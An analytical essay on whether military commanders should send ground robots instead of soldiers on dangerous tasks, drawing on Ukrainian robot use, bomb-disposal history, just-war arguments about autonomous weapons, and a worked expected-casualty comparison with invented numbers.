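# Assigning dangerous military tasks to machines instead of soldiers, and the conflicting oversight commanders face

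## Which dangerous tasks machines do, and who oversees their use

Military commanders increasingly have to choose between sending soldiers into danger and sending a machine instead. Suppose a squad at the front is running out of water and ammunition, and enemy drones are watching the only path to it. The commander can send either two soldiers with packs or a ground robot, which is an uncrewed vehicle on wheels or tracks that a person usually steers from a distance.

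Commanders on the Ukrainian front routinely send machines on dangerous tasks because they would rather lose a robot than two soldiers. The enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the line, according to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that small attack drones have all but stopped trucks from making supply runs. Ground robots, which completed more than 31,000 missions in October 2026, have taken over much of this work. Most of them cost between about $1,000 and $64,000, according to Associated Press figures cited in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*.

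The robot may still not get through, because it moves slowly and mostly over open ground. If it fails, the squad still has no ammunition, and the two soldiers may have to go anyway. A Ukrainian platoon commander with the call sign Miami also told the Associated Press that losing three or four robots in a week is a significant expense.

### The tasks

Armies now give machines seven tasks to spare soldiers the danger: bomb disposal, mine clearance, resupply, casualty evacuation, scouting, holding a position and assault. This order, from least force to most, ranks the tasks rather than the vehicles, because one vehicle may do several of them depending on what its crew fits to it.

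Bomb disposal has the longest record and causes the least dispute. Remote-controlled military vehicles are older. Standing Well Back's *Victorian era Bomb basket*, a post on the history of bomb disposal, includes a picture of British soldiers with captured Goliaths, small demolition vehicles that the German army steered by cable in the Second World War. But the robot that takes the place of a bomb-disposal operator dates from Northern Ireland in 1972. Hansard (1998), the record of British parliamentary debates, contains a decorated bomb-disposal officer's long account of it. Before 1972, operators took bombs apart by hand. Early that year they received Pigstick, a device that fires a jet of water into a bomb to break up its circuits. Its muzzle had to sit within three inches of the bomb, so someone still had to walk up to place it. The bombers adapted by setting timers to run out at about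 the moment the operator would arrive, and by turning to car bombs, against which Pigstick was almost useless. The army responded to the timers with long compulsory waits, which protected operators but let nearly every hand-delivered bomb go off.

Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, a British officer who ran equipment trials, devised the Wheelbarrow to get round this. The RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7* traces the design to a powered three-wheeled garden wheelbarrow, which gave the machine its name. Operators could use it to hook a tow rope to a suspect car in relative safety. Later versions carried Pigstick to the bomb, so that an operator could attack it within minutes of reaching the scene.

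The Wheelbarrow saved operators' lives in Northern Ireland, but fewer than the number of machines lost might suggest. Eight operators died in the twenty months before it came into use in late August 1972, and three died in the sixteen months after, a fall from about 0.4 deaths a month to about 0.2. The officer who supplied these figures was supporting Miller's claim to an inventor's award, but still conceded that the machine did not account for the whole fall. Pigstick had been introduced only months earlier, and numbers this small vary by chance. The officer also counted more than 400 Wheelbarrows lost to bombs between 1972 and 1978, including exports, and suggested that in many of these cases the machine had saved an operator's life. Some surely did, but at the earlier death rate Northern Ireland would have lost about thirty operators over that whole period, and the alternative to losing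 a robot was often to wait a long time and let the bomb explode.

Hardly anyone objects to this use, because a person steers every movement and the force is directed at a bomb. Bystanders benefit too, since towing a car bomb ten metres away could mean broken windows instead of a badly damaged building.

Ground robots in Ukraine both clear and lay mines, but the great majority of their missions are resupply. One Ukrainian special operations unit, Artan, reported that in the summer of 2026 its robots delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies and brought out 45 troops from its own side. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) points out that the unit did not disclose how many vehicles it used or how many journeys they made. The reported totals also don't show how often a robot failed to arrive.

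Robots evacuate the wounded much less often. Ground robots carry out at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). One reason for caution is that the robot protects the stretcher-bearers but leaves the wounded person lying on a slow vehicle in the open. Miami admits that the wounded do not always agree to be carried this way.

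A scouting robot harms nobody directly, but its camera may find targets that artillery or attack drones hit a few minutes later. A robot that holds a position carries a weapon itself. According to Ukrainian officers, a remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldier present. Kirichenko (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that the vehicle needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. It was therefore serviced about 22 times, presumably by people who were not far away.

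The range of tasks extends to assault. In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade, Khartia, attacked near Kharkiv with dozens of machines at once, including mobile gun turrets, exploding ground vehicles and heavy bomber drones, while the crews stayed dispersed behind the front. The brigade's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiariov, said it would not have risked soldiers on such an operation because losses would have been certain, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (2024) reports. If no soldier would have gone, the machines made possible an attack that would otherwise not have happened, rather than taking soldiers' places. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, list among the attractions of robots that commanders can send them on missions for which they would not risk a human life. Saving soldiers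 is a better argument for the supply robot than for the assault robot, because a hungry squad has to be supplied anyway, whereas an attack is optional.

It is uncertain how far armies will go in giving dangerous tasks to machines. Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting. But infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that wheeled and tracked robots cannot reach, and RAND expects ground robots to matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

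### Remote control, autonomy and the loop

People steer most of these robots by remote control, and the machines have little or no autonomy. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Akim, for example, directs robots from a basement less than ten kilometres from the front.

Williams and Scharre's simplest definition of autonomy is the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. Autonomy can be partial or full. An example of partial autonomy is a supply robot that the Lava regiment, a Ukrainian unit specialising in unmanned systems, sent along a 20-kilometre route in October 2026. Another vehicle had already scanned the route with laser pulses to build a three-dimensional model. The robot followed this model, and its software used cameras to identify the road and any obstacles. According to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, the robot drove 93% of the way itself and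 an operator took over for 1.4 kilometres, although some later reports say there was no human intervention. A fully autonomous machine does the whole task once someone has started it. A decade ago, hobbyists could already buy cheap drones that took off, flew a set route and landed on their own.

Related terms describe the person's place in the process. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. For example, a robot's software might highlight a suspected enemy position and leave the operator to decide whether to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The Lava robot fits this description for most of its route. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said that the operator stops being a driver and becomes a "dispatcher". People sometimes add "out of the loop" for machines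 that nobody can interrupt.

Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) recounts that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive. There is no agreed international definition. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple device can therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when a more sophisticated one may not.

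Even specialists apply the definition loosely. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives as an example the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. The system tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them, but if a marine must approve each shot, a human is in the loop and the Bullfrog falls outside the definition. The Pentagon's position is also unclear. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, an arrangement called a human on the loop. When asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, includes both statements, and it is not obvious how to reconcile them.

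### Out of danger and out of the decision

Much confusion about military robots comes from running together two different steps. An army can move a person out of danger, and it can move a person out of the decision. Remote control does the former without the latter. When Akim steers a robot down a shelled road, no soldier is on the road, and every turn is still Akim's choice. (Out of danger is a matter of degree. A basement ten kilometres from the front is well inside the zone that Russian drones can reach.)

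A machine can also make the decision while a person remains in danger. Some military aircraft carry a system that takes control for a few seconds, without the pilot's having any part in the decision, if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. It had its first success over Syria in February 2015.

The aim of sparing soldiers does not by itself justify autonomy. The usual further argument for letting software choose targets is that a remote-controlled machine depends on its link to the operator. An enemy can jam a radio link, and bad weather or a hill can break it. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but it limits the robot's range and shrapnel can cut it. Software that needs no constant link avoids these problems, and may in time let one person supervise several vehicles. These advantages apply to driving at least as much as to shooting, and an army can let software drive while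 keeping a person in charge of every shot.

### Who has a say over the commander

The commander who chooses between the soldiers and the robot answers to the chain of command, the superiors whose lawful orders the commander must obey. A line of oversight is any body, inside or outside that chain, that can review, restrict, question or punish what the commander does.

Superiors have the most direct power because they can order the commander to use a machine, forbid it or attach conditions. They can also press everyone else who must approve it. In a memorandum on anti-drone systems, Pentagon leaders told approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally to finish legal reviews within ten days (reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Military lawyers carry out those reviews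 and can advise that a weapon or a planned use of it is unlawful. Testers establish whether the machine works and can withhold the evidence that an approval depends on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they must check how weapons covered by the American directive perform in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

The legislature writes the law and controls funding. The Pentagon is asking Congress for special authorities for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that it may not get them. Auditors can examine records and spending and publish their findings, but they generally cannot give commanders orders. Courts can punish people or award damages, almost always after the event, and JURIST argues that the law on who is responsible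 when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person has not kept pace with the technology.

Allies can refuse to join an operation, or to lend it their bases and equipment, if the machine does not meet their own standard, and those standards differ. Britain's rules refer to "appropriate human oversight", NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and in September 2025 a group of 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The practical difference between these phrases is hard to judge until someone applies them to a particular machine.

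Suppliers can refuse a sale or write limits into the contract. The AI company Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected that limit on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of weakening safeguards. After a sale, a supplier may have little say in how its product is used. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions about how the Pentagon uses its technology.

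Most of these bodies will never hear about one supply run by an unarmed, remote-controlled robot. If the same vehicle carries a machine gun, several of them take an interest, and if software chooses the targets, nearly all of them do. A superior may want the machine in the field this week while a tester has not finished and an ally wants a person to approve every shot. The commander still has a squad to supply or a position to hold. When should the commander send the machine, and what happens when these bodies disagree?

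## Whether commanders have a duty to send the machine

Almost everyone would agree that the commander with the squad short of water may send the robot. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser went further in a 2010 article, *Moral Predators*, arguing that a commander must send a machine if it can do a dangerous job as well as a person can. Strawser was writing about remote-controlled aircraft such as the Predator, whose pilots decide when to fire from the ground, sometimes on another continent. But the argument does not depend on the machine being an aircraft, and at least one later writer has applied it to weapons that Strawser wanted to ban.

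### The principle of unnecessary risk

The argument starts from Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, which *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes in full. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that meet the demands of justice, do not make the world worse, and do not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

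Applied to aircraft, the argument goes like this:

1. A commander must not order anyone to run a potentially lethal risk that the good goal does not require.
2. A pilot who flies over enemy territory runs such a risk, while a pilot who flies the aircraft from the ground runs almost none.
3. The remote-controlled aircraft can do the job at least as well, without injustice and without making the world worse in some other way.
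4. The risk to a pilot on board is therefore unnecessary, and the commander must use the remote-controlled aircraft.

If a machine would do a dangerous task as well as a soldier, commanders have a duty to send it, and not just permission. The commander chooses the danger, but the soldier faces it and can rarely refuse the order. The commander therefore owes the soldier a reason for the danger, and has none when a machine would do just as well.

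The case for a duty is easiest to make in bomb disposal. Once the British army had Wheelbarrow robots that could carry the Pigstick disruptor up to a suspect car, an officer who left a working robot in the truck and sent an operator on foot with the same disruptor would have needed a good reason. The fact that both methods were allowed would not have been enough.

Strawser also describes drones as one more step in a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies. On that view, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) puts it, drones are essentially no different from weapons people already accept. But this comparison can show only that commanders may use drones. To show that they have a duty to use them, Strawser needs the principle of unnecessary risk, which applies only under certain conditions.

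The principle applies only when the goal is good. It gives a commander in a war of aggression no duty to send robots, because the right course is to stop attacking. It also concerns only how to do a job, so it gives no reason to order an attack like Khartia's near Kharkiv, which the brigade would not have asked soldiers to make. At most, it supports using machines if the attack is justified on other grounds.

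The machine also has to be as capable as the person, because the principle forbids only risks that achieve nothing. Suppose two soldiers with packs could reach the squad in twenty minutes and the robot would take an hour. Sending the soldiers would save forty minutes, so the principle, read literally, no longer forbids it. It also does not help the commander decide whether forty minutes are worth the danger to two people.

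Elsewhere Strawser puts the duty more strongly, saying that leaders must protect people engaged in a justified act "to the greatest extent possible", so long as the protection does not stop them from acting justly. Taken at face value, this could oblige a commander to send a robot that will probably fail. The principle of unnecessary risk is less demanding and easier to defend.

### Extending the duty to autonomous weapons

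Strawser did not think the duty covered autonomous weapons. According to *Review of Strawser’s "Moral Predators"* (2024), an unsigned blog post that goes through the article objection by objection, Strawser limited the argument to weapons with a human in or on the loop. "Moral Predators" recommends that Western nations ban the development of fully autonomous weapons.

Burgoon (2018), in *Weapons of Automated Destruction and the Moral Duty to Protect Warfighters*, starts from the same principle but reaches the opposite conclusion, that commanders must replace soldiers in risky operations with weapons that have no human in the loop whenever feasible. Burgoon's best example is a soldier breaking open a door during urban combat. The door may be booby-trapped, armed people may be waiting behind it, and once it is open the soldier stands in the doorway with little protection. An automated weapon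 could go in first and subdue whoever is inside.

This is a good argument for sending a machine through the door, but not yet for letting it choose whom to shoot. If an operator around the corner can steer the machine, the soldier is already out of the doorway and autonomy makes nobody safer. Burgoon must also show that remote control is inadequate, perhaps because the walls block the signal or the people inside shoot before an operator can react. That will sometimes be true, but it depends on the particular building and machine, and the duty to protect soldiers does not establish it.

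Burgoon also needs the weapon to tell fighters from civilians, and offers some arithmetic on the point. Imagine a weapon that correctly labels 90% of enemy fighters as enemies and 99% of civilians as civilians. It enters an area that most civilians have left, so that of every 1,000 people remaining, 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians. The weapon labels 810 of the fighters as enemies, and one of the civilians. When it labels someone an enemy, it is right 99.9% of the time. (Burgoon's own figure is 98.8%, apparently because the calculation swaps the weapon's two error rates.)

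In a town where 900 of every 1,000 people are civilians, the same weapon would label 90 of the 100 fighters as enemies, along with nine civilians, so one in eleven of its targets would be a civilian. If 990 of every 1,000 people were civilians, more than half of its targets would be. Burgoon accepts that the danger to civilians grows with their share of the population, and wants a very high threshold of confidence before such a weapon may fire. A duty to send the weapon might therefore hold on a front line emptied of civilians but not in a town ten kilometres away, even if the soldiers it would replace face the same danger in both places. *Warfare* (2026) treats the ability to tell appropriate targets from inappropriate ones as a condition of using autonomous weapons at all, so on that view there could be no duty to send a weapon until it met that condition.

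Other defenders of autonomous weapons are more cautious. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, denies that these weapons show enemy soldiers less respect than the weapons armies already use. Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015) holds that armies may use autonomous weapons if they redistribute risk fairly. If both papers are right, a commander is permitted to use an autonomous weapon, but showing that the commander has a duty to use one would require Strawser's principle and the premises missing from Burgoon's example.

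### A duty in law

Strawser's duty is moral. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, looks for a legal duty to use drones and finds none in any treaty. Customary law does not contain one either, because customary law arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and states neither use drones consistently nor believe that they must.

Gross instead derives the duty from existing rules. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, commanders must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even when the expected harm is not excessive, they must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If a drone and an unguided bomb could both destroy a target, and the drone would probably kill fewer civilians, the commander must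 use the drone, because choosing the bomb would neglect a feasible precaution.

Because the rule requires only what is feasible, the duty would be stricter for armies that own drones than for those that do not. Gross thinks the duty should develop case by case, since governments are very unlikely to sign a treaty that obliges them to use drones. It would have many exceptions. Precision is unnecessary where there are no civilians, and in some streets dust and glass scatter the laser beam that guides a missile, so a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate. The duty would also create a perverse incentive, because a state could escape it by not buying drones.

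For the commander with the squad to supply, the main limitation of Gross's duty is that it exists to protect civilians from attacks. Carrying water is not an attack, so the duty doesn't cover the supply robot. And if soldiers on the ground would harm fewer civilians than a drone would, the same reasoning could favour sending the soldiers, though lawyers disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept for civilians' sake. Burgoon maintains that American and British law-of-war manuals explicitly contain Strawser's principle. Even so, a commander could obey an instruction not to risk soldiers needlessly and still, on many days, have good reasons not to send the machine.

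### Killing without risk

One objection applies to armed machines but not to supply robots. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that killing without running any risk weakens an army's traditional justification for killing in war.

Killing is usually murder in peacetime, but in war soldiers may kill each other even though they have done each other no personal wrong and are not to blame for the war. Kaempf argues in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that mutual risk gives them this licence, since each kills in self-defence against the other. They may not kill civilians or prisoners, who threaten nobody. On this argument, an army that can kill without being in danger cannot claim self-defence. The paradox is that the better an army protects its soldiers, the less justification they have for killing. Kahn concludes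 that riskless war must become a kind of policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

Strawser replies that a fighter with a just cause has no duty to share the danger with an unjust enemy. On this view, people become legitimate targets by being responsible for a wrong. Strawser takes the idea from Jeff McMahan, who in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* thanks Strawser for defending it. A police marksman who shoots a gunman from a distant roof is safe, but few people think this makes the shot wrong, because the gunman is threatening others.

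Kahn could accept the marksman because he is a police officer. The marksman may shoot only because the gunman is dangerous now, whereas a soldier may bomb enemy soldiers in their sleep. McMahan's account can justify killing sleeping soldiers if they share responsibility for an unjust war, but it gives no justification to the side that is in the wrong. Most armies believe they are in the right, and the law of war gives both sides the same permissions. A commander who wants a justification that would hold for either side must look elsewhere, perhaps to Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* is the classic modern work on the ethics of war. Walzer regards soldiers on both sides as moral equals but, as Olsthoorn reports, still finds nothing in the rules of war that forbids riskless killing.

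Whether Kahn's objection applies also depends on how much risk it demands. Kaempf admits that perfect symmetry of risk has probably never existed, because every army tries to be safer than its enemy, and asks only for a rough balance across the war as a whole. Ukraine's use of ground robots easily meets that standard, because Akim steers them from a basement that Russian drones can reach and the Ukrainian army is losing people every day. The objection fits the American air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 much better, since enemy fire killed no Americans there.

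Even where Kahn is right, it does not follow that the commander should send a soldier. Kahn's remedy is to restrict the killing, which an army could do by adopting police-like rules about whom it may shoot while still sending the machine.

### Courage

Another objection is that readiness to face danger is part of being a soldier, and an army that gives it up loses something of moral value. Sparrow's *War without virtue?* (2013) approaches the question through the "warrior code", the idea that members of the armed forces have their own morality, built on the virtues of a good warrior. Walzer gives risk a more practical role. He argues that soldiers should try to spare civilians as well as avoid aiming at them, and that accepting some danger to do so is the best evidence that they are serious about it.

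The complaint about striking without risk is much older than drones, though it may still be valid. Gross recalls that in 1139 a Church council forbade using archers and slingers against Christians, and that knights hated the crossbow because its user could strike without risking being struck.

Olsthoorn's reply is that courage is the wrong virtue to put first. Suppose that a drone would endanger civilians less than a low-flying aircraft with a pilot on board. An army that sent the pilot anyway, to show its willingness to accept risk, would be putting both the pilot and the civilians in more danger to prove its valour. What defines soldiers, Olsthoorn argues, is the restraint with which they use violence, and an operator at a desk can show restraint or fail to. (Operators do not escape all harm. Some suffer from post-traumatic stress, or from what psychologists call moral injury, the lasting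 distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.)

The commander with the squad to supply has a simpler reply. People may choose to risk their own lives to be brave, but a commander who orders two soldiers down a path that enemy drones are watching, so that they can be brave, is making that choice for them.

The courage objection is stronger as a practical worry. If robots take over most supply runs, fewer soldiers will know how to make one under fire, and someone may have to when a robot breaks down. This is a reason to train soldiers for the job, perhaps at some risk to them, but it can hardly justify sending them when a working robot would do.

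### When other things are not equal

Strawser's argument is conditional. Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, simplifies it to the claim that using drones is justified if they reduce civilian casualties compared with other means. The historian Mark LeVine had criticised arguments of this form, and Bertram found LeVine's observation disturbing. A government that wants to use drones can easily quote the conclusion without the condition. Strawser has tried to prevent this. The Foreign Policy Association's *The morality and effectiveness of US drone policy* quotes him as saying that he is not defending current American policy and that the moral question is separate.

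In practice it is hard to tell whether the condition holds. Strawser cites figures suggesting that drones killed far fewer noncombatants per combatant killed than conventional forces did. But Gross reports two counts of the civilians killed by American drones in Pakistan in 2008, 28 and 175. With estimates that far apart, it is hard to have much confidence in any comparison with other weapons.

The choice of comparison matters as well. A drone may kill fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft would on the same mission. But Olsthoorn points out that armies also use drones where they would never send a crewed aircraft, as in Pakistan and Yemen, and compared with no strike at all the drone kills more. (Whether safer weapons make governments too ready to use force is a larger question.)

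The people living under the drones may also see them as cowardly. A commander of the Pakistani Taliban claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families, though he had good reason to exaggerate. Strawser's first answer to this kind of objection is "So be it", but the blog post on *Moral Predators* notes that he then concedes that armies should not use drones if studies showed that they made it harder to win over the local population. This is a large concession, because it lets public opinion far from the target cancel the duty, and a commander at the front is poorly placed to measure that opinion.

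A defender of Strawser can treat the principle as a demand for reasons, so it would go too far to say that the duty hardly ever applies. A commander who sends people when a machine is available should be able to explain what the danger to them achieves. The commander could answer that they will get there before the ammunition runs out, but not merely that the unit has always sent people. On this reading, the principle still matters when other things are unequal, because the commander has to justify sending people. This is much more modest than the subtitle of *Moral Predators*, which refers to a "duty to employ" uninhabited aircraft.

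### Machines that can afford to hold fire

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood grants advocates of lethal autonomous weapons almost all their claims, then argues that their own premises count against making the weapons lethal.

The advocates begin with the failings of human soldiers. In a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Those who were very angry were twice as likely to behave unethically. A robot does not get angry or want revenge, and it may aim better and process information faster than a person. Above all, it does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a boy with what may be a toy gun has perhaps a second to decide whether to shoot, and a mistake could be fatal, whereas a robot can move closer and look.

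Wood agrees, and argues that such a machine would not need to kill. Soldiers often shoot to kill because anything slower or gentler would put them in too much danger. For a machine that has excellent aim and removes that danger, the reason disappears. Killing would then be unnecessary, and both morality and law forbid unnecessary harm in war. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Wood adds that states must show that a weapon complies with this rule before they deploy it. The argument does not apply to autonomous weapons that do not kill, which Wood defends.

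The legal part of this is open to challenge. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) rejects the idea that attackers must choose the least harmful way of dealing with an enemy fighter. If it is right, an army may lawfully kill an enemy soldier whom it could have wounded or captured. Wood's moral argument would still stand, because a lawful act can still be wrong.

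A more serious difficulty is that a machine with no life of its own to defend may be defending other people. The vehicle that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days presumably had infantry somewhere behind it. If it had waited until each approaching soldier's intentions were clear, the enemy might have destroyed only the vehicle, but would then have been free to move on to people. Wood's argument works best where delay endangers nobody else, but at many positions delay would endanger others.

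The argument is also strongest against very capable machines. Software that can interpret a scene well enough to be trusted to choose targets might well be able to wait, move closer or aim to disable. If it cannot interpret the scene that well, it should not be choosing targets. But a machine might distinguish fighters from civilians better than an exhausted nineteen-year-old soldier does and still have no way to stop a fighter except a machine gun.

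Wood's point about patience also applies to remote-controlled weapons, because their operators are in little or no danger. Strawser similarly argues that drone pilots are less tempted to break the rules and can look again before they fire. So an army can get a more patient shooter without handing the decision to software.

### Which tasks the duty covers

The duty is best supported for unarmed machines, especially in bomb disposal, mine clearance and resupply. These machines kill nobody, so the objections about riskless and needless killing do not apply, and objections about courage have little force against a robot carrying water. Even writers who oppose armed robots accept this use. Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of armed robots, reports in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that the number of ground robots in the Middle East conflicts rose from 150 in 2004 to between 6,000 and 12,000. Most dealt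 with roadside bombs or searched dangerous places, and he says they saved many soldiers' lives.

The argument for a duty to send a robot is weaker for casualty evacuation, because the commander must protect the wounded person on the robot as well as the stretcher-bearers it keeps out of danger. When a scouting robot's images guide an artillery strike, the case for sending it depends partly on whether the strike is justified.

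A duty to send a remote-controlled machine to attack depends on further conditions. The attack must be justified whoever carries it out, and the machine must not put civilians in more danger than soldiers would. For an autonomous weapon, the commander also needs grounds for thinking that the software can tell fighters from civilians in that particular place, and that a remote-controlled machine could not do the job. The danger to soldiers does not show that any of these conditions is met.

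Even for resupply, Strawser's principle settles the question only when the robot is at least as likely to get through as the two soldiers. Often the robot is slower or less reliable, or another squad needs it more. The commander then has to weigh the danger to the soldiers against the chance that a squad gets no ammunition.

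## Comparing the risks of sending a person and sending a machine

A commander can compare sending soldiers with sending a robot by estimating the expected casualties of each choice. To do this, the commander multiplies the number of people exposed by each person's chance of being killed or wounded. The result is an average, so if a supply run has expected casualties of 0.06, a hundred such runs would kill or wound about six people.

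Calculating the risk of sending soldiers takes one multiplication. The calculation for a robot is longer, because the robot may fail and leave the job undone, and because people still have to steer it and sometimes go out to retrieve it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Two soldiers carrying packs each have a 3% risk of becoming a casualty on the round trip to the squad, so the expected number of casualties from sending them is 2 × 0.03, or 0.06.

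The robot fails on 20% of its runs, and the two soldiers then have to go, which adds 0.2 × 0.06, or 0.012, expected casualties per run. The risk to teams that recover broken-down robots adds 0.006, and the risk to operators, who may be working within range of enemy drones, adds 0.002. The robot's total is 0.020 expected casualties per run, a third of the soldiers' 0.06, so sending it first prevents an expected 0.04 casualties per run.

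That assumes the squad can wait. Suppose instead that the robot is going to collect a badly wounded soldier, and that each failure causes an average of 0.2 casualties in the waiting unit. With a 0.2 chance of failure, this adds 0.04 expected casualties, and the robot's advantage disappears.

| Source of risk | Two soldiers | Robot, routine supply | Robot, urgent evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who go at once | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
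| Soldiers who go after the robot fails | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Recovery teams | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Operators | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Harm to the waiting unit | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Expected casualties (invented) | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

How unreliable can the robot be before the commander should send soldiers straight away? Let *c* be the expected casualties of the soldiers' trip, *f* the robot's failure rate, *d* the harm to the waiting unit each time the robot fails, and *k* the combined risk to operators and recovery teams. Sending the robot first has expected casualties of *f* × (*c* + *d*) + *k*. Setting this equal to *c* gives the break-even failure rate:

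*f* = (*c* − *k*) / (*c* + *d*)

For routine supply, the robot's break-even failure rate is 0.052 / 0.06, or about 87%. A robot that usually fails is still worth trying first, because a failure means losing only some time and a machine. For the urgent evacuation, the break-even rate is 0.052 / 0.26, or 20%, so a robot that gets through four times in five is no better than sending people.

The break-even rate also depends on how dangerous the route is. If each soldier ran a 10% risk instead of 3%, the rate for the urgent case would rise from 20% to 48%. The commander should therefore be willing to accept a less reliable robot on a more dangerous route.

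*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), a study of how Ukraine uses these machines, describes an extreme case. A wounded soldier lay near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him never came back, and the seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him out alive. The failure rate was 86%. But if each member of a three-person rescue team had faced a 50% risk, the break-even failure rate would have been higher, at 88%, even with the same penalty for delay.

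### What the example leaves out

The example treats the risk to recovery teams as fixed, although they mostly go out when a robot has broken down. If their risk rises in proportion to failures, the break-even rate for routine supply falls from 87% to 64%, while the rate for the urgent case stays at 20%. The risk to people is falling in some units. According to CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, engineers have adapted one robot, nicknamed Mr. Hook, to recover stranded machines.

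It also assumes that soldiers always arrive. If they fail to arrive on 5% of urgent runs, with the same harm to the waiting unit, their total rises to 0.070 and the robot's rises only to 0.062, so the robot again has a slightly lower total.

A more serious problem is that the soldiers who follow a failed robot probably face more than the average danger. Robots tend to fail when enemy drones are watching the route, which also makes it more dangerous for people. Suppose each soldier's risk is 9% on days when the robot fails and 1.5% on other days. The robot's reliability and the soldiers' average risk of 3% are unchanged, but the robot's total for routine supply more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.044, which removes most of the saving.

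The commander can often avoid this by sending another robot instead of the soldiers. If failures were independent, two robots in a row would both fail only 4% of the time. But the failures may be linked, because the drone that hit the first robot may still be in the area when the second arrives.

Finally, the example counts a death the same as a broken ankle, includes no cost for the robot, and leaves out everyone who is not on the commander's side.

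### Ukraine's supply robots

Most of the evidence that could replace the invented numbers comes from Ukraine, where nearly all ground robots are remote-controlled. The defence ministry counted 7,511 missions in January 2026, 25,143 in August and 111,377 across all eight months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The ministry usually describes these as logistics and evacuation missions, but *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026) reports its March figure as "combat and logistics" missions, so the category may not have stayed the same.

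Most of the early growth in missions came from more units using robots. *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of these units rose from 117 to 230 between January and May, while missions per unit fell slightly, from about 64 to 61.

Robots are rarely used for combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own robot battalion, logistics and evacuation make up about 95% of robot tasks and combat only 2%, according to Bidochko. A shortage of robots may be part of the reason. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* attributes the rarity of combat missions to this shortage, not to reluctance.

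Commanders most need to know the failure rate, but they can't work it out from the ministry's count. Kyiv Independent explains that the system logs successful missions, for which units earn credits towards new equipment. A robot lost halfway to the squad is not included in the total.

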